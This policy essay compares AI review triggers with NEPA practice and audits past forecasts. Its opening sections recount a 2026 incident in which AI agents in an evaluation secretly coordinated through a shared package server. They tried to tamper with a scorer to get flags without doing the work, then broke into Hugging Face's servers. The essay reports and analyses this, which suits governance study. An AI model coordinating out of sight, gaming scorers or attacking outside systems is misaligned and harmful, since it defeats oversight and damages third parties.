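A trigger combines an event, such as the start of training or a public release, with a test of which models or companies the rule covers. Most of the bills before Congress use release as the event. A review at release would have been too late for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The attack is a good test case for where a trigger should go because OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts of it.

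### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can reach. In spring 2026 the sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, which models could use to install software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May. During a training run, an agent (a model working through a task on its own) left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet by making Artifactory send a request on its behalf. In many of these training environments, OpenAI had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents.

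An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused Artifactory to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders handling the outage did not realise the board existed.

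In one of the evaluations, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task started a new message board, and within four hours agents had worked out how to get the flags without doing the break-ins. They had read ExploitGym's paper and code online, which suggested that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. Many set out to learn how the scorer worked, or to tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this effort gained them nothing.

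The search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day, agents exploited two previously unknown flaws to steal secrets from the company's servers and run commands on them. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported.

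The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, and the main model was internal. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most of the evidence on that comes from the company itself.

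Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. By then, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says that an alarm there on 19 July led its investigators to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and that it then told Hugging Face. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

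### Before training

The earliest possible trigger is a plan to train a model. At that point the developer can still change anything, but assessors have no model to test. NEPA has the same difficulty. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups sought a single impact statement for coal development across the northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court held that federal officials did not owe one, because they had made no proposal for the region as a whole and so there was no regional plan to analyse. A developer could exploit a similar rule by keeping its plans informal, or by calling a large training run an experiment until it began.

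The start of training is easier to identify, since thousands of chips begin work on a particular job. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer, before starting initial training, to have a written safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down fully. A developer could try to avoid such a rule by continuing to train an old model indefinitely instead of starting a new one.

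Reviewers at this stage can inspect the systems around the model, even though they cannot predict much about the model itself. In early May, nobody was likely to foresee a message board made of software packages, but a reviewer could have asked which services the sandboxes shared, whether anyone was monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and who had the authority to stop a run. These questions would have been useful, because OpenAI says that its monitors were not running on the July evaluations and that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made the claim about its current system after studying the attack, so it may overstate how well the system would have worked.

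The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires no review at this point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could threaten everyone. Its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticises it for requiring no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The criticism is mostly right. In the U.S. Senate text, "deploy" means giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deploying without taking part in federal testing does not cover models used only internally. But the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a training run as a developer, and developers must hand over material on request, so officials could ask about a model in training if they knew about it. Requiring developers to notify officials when a large run starts would fix much of the problem with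 little added burden.

### Dangerous abilities and internal use

A capability trigger would require a review once a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. This trigger fits the risk better than a fixed date does. Evaluators can test the model because it already exists, and the developer can still add safeguards or limit access, although it will have paid for most of the training by then.

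Dean Ball, the critic of Colorado's law, and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that this trigger would give companies a perverse incentive not to investigate or disclose what their models can do. The public currently depends on those companies for most of its knowledge about dangerous capabilities. A law could reduce the problem by requiring tests at fixed points in training, but companies could still test half-heartedly, and people would still disagree about which results were dangerous enough to require a review.

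Another difficulty is that a capability test can itself be dangerous, as the July attack showed. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do, and had reduced the models' safeguards for that purpose. If a law required review only after such a test produced a result, the harm could happen during the test, so someone has to check the containment before the test begins.

The next possible trigger is internal use, though in practice it overlaps with testing. Evaluators can examine the model that employees will actually use, and the developer can still change its plans without affecting customers. But internal use has no clear beginning. Researchers try out saved copies of a model during training, and a company can describe almost anything its staff do as research. It is also unclear whether an evaluation counts as "use". A statute could avoid these ambiguities by naming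 a more concrete event, such as the first time anyone gives a model tools that can run code or reach a network outside the sandbox. That definition would also need to cover access that a model gains without permission.

The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, handles internal use through summaries that large developers send to the government about every three months. The first note in Artifactory appeared 70 days before OpenAI's public disclosure, so the episode could have fallen between two summaries. A summary also contains only what the company has recognised as a risk, and at the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and had let the evaluation continue.

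Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident that began in an internal test.

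The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) probably would not have applied to OpenAI's research model. The bill covers a company only for technology that it offers to third parties and that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the model met neither condition. Officials could argue that an attack on another company's servers was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, but that would not bring the model under the bill.

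### Release

Release is the easiest event to verify, because customers notice it. Just before release, the developer has its test results and can still postpone the launch, limit access to some customers or withhold the weights. This makes release a sensible time to review what customers and criminals might do with a model, but not what the model might do inside the company.

Some models never reach this point. In July, OpenAI called the more capable model in the attack "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, the company said the model was for internal use only and not intended for release. The two descriptions can be reconciled, but they show why a duty should not depend on a developer's stated plans for a model.

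A release review could also have examined a much safer version of the model. After the attack, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An assessor who tested the customer version might have found little wrong while employees were running the same model without those protections.

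The definition of release also leaves some room for avoidance. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act excludes access given to a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating a model. This exception lets outside testers begin work before the developer has published a report, but a company could also use it to run a long "evaluation programme" in which dozens of partners used the model for their ordinary business. Limiting the number of partners or the length of the programme would make this harder.

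### Changes after release

A model may change considerably after its review, so the FRONTIER Act would require a new report for a "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. Its examples are publishing weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular because it uses the need for an assessment to decide which changes need one. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write clearer criteria, whereas the state laws leave most of this judgement to developers.

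An early version of SB 1047 used a much broader term, "post-training modification". According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it covered any change to a model's capabilities, including changes made by removing safeguards, providing tools or data, or combining the model with other software. Such changes can make a model more dangerous, but requiring a full review for each one would be unworkable because customers connect models to new data and software every day.

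NEPA's categorical exclusions suggest a compromise. A regulator could list routine changes that need no new assessment, such as fixing a crash or translating a menu, and withdraw the exclusion if a test showed an unusual jump in a dangerous ability. Environmental agencies can base exclusions on their experience of many similar projects, but AI regulators have little such experience, so their early exclusions should probably be narrow.

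Developers could also divide a large change into small ones. Highway agencies can do the same under NEPA by treating a long road as several short ones, none of which has significant effects alone. Courts have often rejected the division when the sections would make little sense without each other. Suppose an AI rule requires a new review when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10 percent, and a company releases five updates that each raise the score by 4 percent. No update triggers a review, but together they raise the score by about 22 percent. The rule should compare each update with the last version that assessors reviewed in full. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not specify which version to use for the comparison.

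### Which models and companies count

Any of these events also needs a threshold, or a student training a small model would owe the same report as OpenAI.

| Measure | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | for the fuller duties, revenue above $500 million in the past year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | more than 10^26 operations | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
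| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | the same | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | at least $500 million of revenue from the system in the previous calendar year |

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both count operations cumulatively, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains for the California law. Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 operations for initial training and then another 5×10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Neither phase reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.1×10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model.

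Cumulative counting works well for a review at release, because the developer knows the total by then. It works less well for a review at the start of training. The developer in the example could truthfully say that its first run was below the threshold, and would cross the threshold only when the reinforcement learning was four-fifths complete. To catch such a model in time, a law would have to count planned operations as well as those already used.

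The FRONTIER Act's company tests also have a gap, because a company must have both high spending and some revenue to count as a large developer. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product could train a very powerful model and use it internally without meeting the definition. It would owe no summaries on internal use, even though it would do all its risky work before any release. A test based on spending alone would cover it.

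### What a count of operations misses

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan could find no research showing that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations. They describe that threshold in SB 1047 as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. They accept that laws often need proxies, but argue that this one is getting worse.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It did better on many tasks when given more computing power and time for each question, neither of which counts as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on parts of the same task without any of them coming near the bill's threshold.

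More efficient training methods cause a related problem. Suppose they halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 2.5×10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce official could raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help if cheaper computing brought ordinary companies above the threshold and spread the regulator's few experts too thinly, but it would not help with small models that have become dangerous. The Kill Switch Act is more flexible, since the Homeland Security Department would revise its definitions every year. Without revision, however, its $100 million threshold would also loosen as computing got cheaper. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before reaching it.

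How to count the operations is also open to argument. Developers use existing models to generate training data, restart runs that fail and abandon techniques that do not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these operations should count. In the example above, suppose 1.5×10^25 of the operations went on an experiment that did not improve the model. The total is 1.1×10^26 if they are included, and the law applies, but only 9.5×10^25 if they are left out, and it does not. A company close to the threshold would have good reason to leave them out, and an inspector would need to understand its training records in detail to challenge that.

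### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly base reporting duties on the company rather than on particular models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Such a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, including those still in training. It would also file an additional report before a decision likely to greatly increase capability or add serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

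They compare this with the regulation of banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed, so regulators supervise the whole firm. AI developers resemble banks in this respect, because some of their worst mistakes, such as failing to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign spy, may have nothing to do with a particular model's properties.

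The July attack supports the argument. OpenAI would have met a spending test long before 12 May, regardless of whether the research model was new, how many operations had gone into it or whether anyone planned to sell it. The weaknesses were in shared software, monitoring and the handling of alarms, which a supervisor could have examined across the company.

Counting affiliated companies together would make it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act would do this, and other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one. There are also so few firms at the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be conspicuous.

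A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a small company that cheaply builds a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. One option is to cover a company if it either spends above the threshold or has a model that passes a danger level in a required test, though someone would still have to decide which small companies to test.

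A spending test also doesn't determine when a covered company must stop and check its work. Regular reports can miss a ten-week crisis, so the company would still need a review triggered by specific events. For the risks that led to the July attack, the right time for that review is before a model first runs code in an environment it might escape, even if the company calls the run a test. A later review before release could then focus on what outsiders might do with the model.

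## How well effects can be predicted before release

A review before release can be no better than its forecasts. Hardly anyone has systematically checked forecasts about AI models against later events, but researchers have been auditing environmental impact statements since the 1980s. They found that agencies usually identified the right effects but often described them too vaguely or optimistically to help decision-makers.

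### Environmental forecasts and their outcomes

Federal agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements in the decade after NEPA became law. Paul Culhane led an early audit of them and summarised his results in *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (Environment Canada, 1987), the proceedings of a 1985 conference. *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) covered the subject at book length.

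Culhane's team drew 150 statements at random and chose 29 of the projects for fieldwork, including dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing developments. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a figure for the expected effect, and only one included a numerical probability that the effect would occur.

The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the forecasts, using official records and 120 interviews. Adequate figures existed for only 53 percent, so the researchers judged the rest from documents, interviews or whether an agency had done what it promised. They rated 65 outcomes as close to the forecast and only 15 as inconsistent with it. Another 64 matched forecasts so vague that many other outcomes would have matched too. Most of the others were larger or smaller than predicted, or too unclear to judge.

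In one of the vague forecasts, the federal housing department wrote that the schools had enough capacity for the children who would live in an apartment complex in St. Paul, Minnesota. The local school had about 300 pupils, and its enrolment could have fallen or doubled without proving the forecast wrong. Culhane still defended the forecast as perfectly sensible, arguing that Congress passed NEPA to make agencies think and to expose their plans to criticism, not to supply auditors with neat data.

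He was right about the schools, because a planner mainly needed to know whether the children would fit. Vagueness does more harm when people disagree about whether a danger exists at all, and the forecasts were least accurate on such questions. Effects that had been controversial beforehand averaged 2.29 on the team's four-point accuracy scale, compared with 2.80 for all effects. In one case, the department had approved a subdivision in Virginia next to a police firing range, writing that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, poor shooting by a group of military police sent a few dozen stray bullets into houses and gardens there.

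The team found only three effects that nobody had anticipated and five more that agencies had badly understated. These numbers are probably too low, because interviewees could report only what they had noticed.

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, measured only important forecasts that were numerical and testable. He reviewed 181 impact statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. The forecasts were on average 44 percent accurate, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure averages how close each forecast came, rather than counting the share that were right. Accuracy was lower where a warning would have been most useful, averaging 33 percent when the damage turned out worse than expected and 53 percent when it was as bad as expected or milder.

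A later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could test 488 of them, or 56 percent, and rated 79 percent of those as accurate or nearly so. That means 44 percent of all the predictions were both testable and at least nearly accurate. Buckley's much less favorable result isn't directly comparable, because he measured how far each prediction was from the outcome, whereas the British auditors sorted predictions into categories. The auditors found only six effects that nobody had predicted.

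*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that in the few existing studies, assessors rarely miss an effect entirely but often get its size wrong. They also tend to leave their uncertainty out of the report, perhaps to look confident and avoid challenge.

### When approval depends on a good forecast

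Some of the errors seem to come more from optimism than from ignorance. Maest, Kuipers and colleagues (2006) studied 24 American mines in detail in *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*. The mines' environmental statements forecast water pollution twice, first ignoring the planned safeguards and then assuming that they would work. The forecasts that ignored the safeguards were more accurate. Nearly all the forecasts that assumed the safeguards would work predicted acceptable water quality, and with few exceptions the agency could not have approved the mine without such a prediction.

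*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, a later summary by Maest and Kuipers, reported that 76 percent of the 25 mines it covered had polluted surface water or groundwater beyond legal standards. Safeguards had failed at 16 of the 25. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, a presentation by Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2008), discloses that Earthworks, a group that campaigns against mining pollution, funded the project. The researchers chose mines partly because records were available, so the percentages may not hold for mines in general.

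Culhane found that agencies mostly kept their promises to limit damage, but a safeguard can be installed as promised and still fail. The lining a mining company puts under a waste heap can leak, and users can get around an AI developer's filter. An AI impact statement should therefore give two forecasts, one with the safeguards working and one without them, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the safeguards.

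Forecasts of benefits can be just as optimistic. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, checked the economic case for three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. Regulators had approved the mines partly because the benefits seemed to outweigh the damage, but the mines produced only 59 percent of the predicted employment and 34 percent of the predicted corporate tax revenue. Three mines are a small sample, but an assessor who weighed a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act would require, would need to treat a developer's sales forecasts with caution.

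Accidents are a harder test of prediction. In the Environment Canada volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee compared predicted accidents with real ones at energy sites. At an oil store in Louisiana, officials expected only local fires, with smoke and some damaged vegetation. In 1978 an accident during work on a well there released 72,000 barrels of oil, killed a worker and started a fire that burned for six days. Monitors later found damage to marsh plants but none to animals. The officials had roughly predicted the kinds of environmental damage, but had not expected an accident that large.

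Regulators had estimated how much radiation a large break in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania would release. The accident in March 1979 instead resulted from wrongly closed valves, a relief valve that stuck open and operators who switched off the emergency cooling pumps. The regulators had foreseen a loss of coolant but not how it would happen. The Hugging Face breach came from a similar series of small failures.

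### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

As technology, the first language models to come with prominent public warnings are now history. But enough time has passed to check the warnings.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in a fairly convincing style. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released progressively larger versions while outside partners studied the risks. The partners found that readers often believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI's follow-up report that year found people discussing misuse online, but little sign that they had gone further. When the company released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had judged the model's abilities fairly accurately but, at least in the short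 term, overestimated how much people would misuse it.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and government processes, fraudulent academic essays and pretexts for scams as possible misuses. The company offered GPT-3 through its own servers, so it could monitor how customers used it. It had worried most about political influence campaigns, but in March 2022 it reported that the misuse it had detected included spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

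The list also included cheating on essays, which became a problem for schools almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But the paper gave no probabilities, so a head teacher who read it in 2020 could not have known that cheating on essays would matter sooner than the abuse of government processes. A long enough list of possible harms will nearly always include the one that happens, but for anyone who has to prepare, such a list has the same defect as the forecast about the schools in St. Paul.

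OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, based partly on tests by more than 50 outside experts. It covered twelve areas of risk, including weapons, hacking, disinformation and privacy. One of its clearest successes was its warning about overreliance, in which people trust a fluent answer and stop checking it. Courts in several countries have since punished lawyers for citing fake cases that chatbots generated.

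OpenAI also asked forecasters how GPT-4's launch might affect competition between AI companies. They expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the pressure on rivals to hurry. OpenAI released it without the extra delay, so nobody can check whether they were right.

### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI and the many elections due. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary.

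Such cases remained fairly rare. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 AI-generated items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election and political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI worldwide. They found no deceptive intent in half, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

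These studies could have missed deception in private messages, which are hard to observe, and finding no evidence of a changed election result does not show that no votes changed. But the forecasts of large-scale deception were wrong for 2024, mainly because forecasters paid more attention to how easily people could make fakes than to whether campaigns needed better ones. This finding applies to the tools and voters of 2024, and more persuasive models could lead to a different result.

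### Flattery and emotional reliance

Some of the most widespread effects of chatbots got little attention in the early documents. When OpenAI's researchers wrote about overreliance in 2023, they mostly meant trusting wrong answers, not depending on a chatbot for comfort or company. Yet emotional attachment could have been imagined, since in the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their remarks into questions.

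In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, OpenAI reported that testers had spoken to the model's voice version as if they had a bond with it, and said the effect needed further study. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or some 1.2 million people, sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Attachment is not always harmful, and OpenAI used its own measure. The company did not say it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models until that month, 14 months after it had described the risk.

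OpenAI also underestimated the risk of flattery. Since at least 2022, researchers had been measuring models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured flattery. Users in the trials had liked the new version, so its flattery counted in its favour.

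Hacking shows a different gap between testing and use. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported better results on hacking exercises but judged that neither model had catastrophically risky abilities. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed had Chinese state backing had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and claimed to be testing defences for a security firm. The episode doesn't clearly contradict the May judgement, because "catastrophically risky" is a high bar and the card set no numerical threshold for less serious attacks, but that vagueness also made the card a poor guide to what happened.

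Outsiders had no published forecast to check against the largest AI incident of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, because California's law required no public report on the internal model that carried out most of it.

### Asking researchers and crowds to foresee harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the good and bad broader impacts of their work. The next year it relaxed the rule and moved the question about harm into a general checklist. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) cites a study by Ashurst and colleagues, which found that authors had struggled with the task and that the quality of their reflections was spotty at best. The study assessed how well authors had thought about harm and did not test whether their predictions came true.

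Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies about what kept them from assessing the societal impact of their work. The obstacles included pressure to innovate quickly, misconceptions about what counts as societal impact and a lack of support from employers. Relations with product teams also mattered, since company research can quickly end up in products. Deng's team designed a new assessment template with these researchers and 16 people experienced in such reviews, then had 15 interns try it for a week. A better template might help researchers who want to think about harm, but it would not give them more time.

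People outside the field can widen the range of harms considered. Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, used answers from online workers paid to say whether particular US government algorithms could harm society, and why. They discarded about a third of the explanations as too poor to use. Each additional worker, up to the five they examined, raised new subjects, but fewer each time. The study counted the kinds of concern workers raised but did not measure how often they were right. A developer could use this cheap method, or a language model prompted to brainstorm, to find gaps in its list of tests, but would need another method to estimate how likely each harm was.

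### Abilities, uses and effects on society

Developers have been better at forecasting what a model can do than how people will use it or how society will change as a result. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training loss (its average error at predicting text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also predicted the model's score on part of a programming test fairly well. Forecasts of particular abilities can still fail, but evaluators can correct many of those errors before release by testing the finished model.

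Use is harder to forecast, because it depends on what people want and on their alternatives. Culhane's audit describes a harbour near Boston where the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened the channel as planned, expecting that larger tankers would use it and save money by moving the same cargo in fewer ships. Instead, the number of ships entering with a draft of at least 30 feet fell from about 30 to 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that had been the main customer for large tankers closed. The early warnings about GPT-2 were wrong about use in much the same way.

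Effects on society are the hardest to forecast because they also depend on how employers, schools and governments respond. Researchers often predict something narrower instead. In 2023 a team from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of their tasks. The team did not say when this would happen or how many people would lose their jobs, so later employment figures could not prove the estimate wrong.

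Before release, assessors should be most confident about what a model can do and less confident about how people will use it. For effects on jobs, education or public debate, they would do better to name the statistics the developer will track than to predict a result.

### When a predicted harm does not happen

If a company warns of a harm, takes precautions and then sees no harm, either the warning was false or the precautions worked. The company has an interest in concluding that the precautions worked, though its critics usually prefer to think the warning was false.

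In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 over fears of misuse, two recent Brown University graduates rebuilt a model of about the same size and published it. No wave of misuse followed their release or OpenAI's own full release in November. The delay therefore cannot have prevented the predicted harm, although it did give researchers time to study detection.

The answer is less clear for the 2024 elections. After the New Hampshire calls, the US communications regulator declared that existing law already restricted AI-generated voices in robocalls, and technology companies removed some deceptive accounts. These measures may have stopped or deterred some attempts. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that campaigns could deceive voters just as cheaply without AI. If so, campaigns had little reason to use it.

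A developer can also count blocked attempts as evidence of whether a warning about misuse was right. If a filter stops 5,000 serious requests for help with phishing in a month, people evidently want that help, and the filter may be preventing harm. If it stops three, the warning was probably exaggerated, although people may be getting round the filter unnoticed. The count is most useful if the developer has said beforehand how many attempts it expects.

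### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a measurable outcome and a probability. Forecasts with all three can be graded with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

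Suppose a developer had published the following four claims with a new model, each covering the six months after release.

| Claim | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside team publishes a method that defeats the model's weapons filter | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| The developer bans more than 1,000 accounts for running romance scams | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| More than 1% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, by a published measure | 10% | no | 0.01 |
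| Police or a national cyber agency confirm that criminals used the model to break into a hospital | 20% | no | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.58, so the score is 0.145. A forecaster who gave every outcome a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, so the developer did better than chance. Nearly all of its error came from underrating romance scams, so it knows to examine that risk more closely next time. Under the same rule, the housing department's claim that there was "no possibility" of stray bullets would have scored 1, the worst possible score, and its remark about the schools could not have been scored.

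A score based on four claims from one release could easily be luck. A company could also improve its average by adding claims that are almost certain to come true. A regulator could prevent that by setting the same questions for every developer and comparing their answers with those of independent forecasters. Someone other than the developer should judge whether the claims came true, because a company could keep the number of banned accounts below 1,000 by banning fewer people.

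Scoring works worst for the most serious risks. If one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent, another puts it at 0.01 percent and nothing happens, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The second assessor gets the better score, but the difference is negligible and is almost no evidence of who was right. It makes more sense to score forecasts of the steps that would have to come first, such as an outside team defeating the weapons filter within 90 days. Those steps happen often enough for assessors to learn from their mistakes.

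## Public comment, trade secrets and dangerous information

Outsiders can correct a forecast only if they see it in time. Under NEPA's traditional procedure, the public typically had 45 days to comment on a draft impact statement, and the comments and the agency's answers went into the record. If someone later sued, a judge could see which objections the agency had received and how it had dealt with them. The frontier AI laws now in force do not require a similar comment process.

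### What comments could add

Many people know things about a language model's likely effects that its developer does not. Hospital technicians know which machines run software too old to update, and therefore how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do. Fraud investigators know which parts of a scam take criminals the most time. People who speak less common languages may notice that a safeguard works well in English but badly in their own language. Outside researchers can point out that a test was too easy.

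A 45-day public comment period would use up nearly all of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. A developer could avoid most of this delay by publishing its test plan for comment while the model is still in training. Commenters could then suggest harms to test for and alternatives to a general release, though they would have no test results to respond to. Mehta and colleagues suggest treating users' feedback after release like public comments on an impact statement, sorting it by standard measures and using it to update the documentation.

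### Whether comments change decisions

Stevenson (2025) reported in *Interior's NEPA changes largely cut public out of permitting process* that at least four agencies were cutting back comment periods under NEPA. The Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group, objects in *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025) that the cutbacks will make reviews worse, because comments on drafts often change decisions.

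Decent evidence supports that claim. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of them and credited public comments in 69 of those cases. In 45 statements they changed their plans for limiting damage, and credited comments every time. They switched to a new preferred alternative much less often, in 21 of 104. The study reports that comments substantively altered 62 percent of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with 69 out of 108 (64 percent) for alternatives alone, but either figure is well over half. A bigger weakness is that the study relies on agencies' own accounts, and an agency may credit the public for a change it made for fear of a lawsuit.

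Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, found less influence. They used software to sort the sentences of 27 Californian water and energy statements by subject, such as habitat or climate change, and found no substantive shift in emphasis between draft and final versions. But this method measures how much attention each subject receives, so it can miss changes in decisions. An agency that moved a power line away from a wetland might still give wetlands the same share of the final text. Both studies could therefore be right if agencies tend to adjust projects in response to comments without changing what they consider important.

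Agencies also respond more readily to small requests. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that federal agencies made changes to regulations more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, but much less often when it asked for a different policy. An AI developer with a launch date would probably also be more willing to correct an unclear sentence about a test than to postpone the launch. Requiring the developer to state in writing what it changed, and why it left the rest unchanged, would at least make this pattern visible.

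### Mass comments and machine-written ones

The 1977 final impact statement for an oil storage site in a Texas salt dome listed each comment and its reply in fifteen pages. A 2020 statement drew about 59,000 comments, according to Mehta and colleagues. At five minutes per comment, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read them all.

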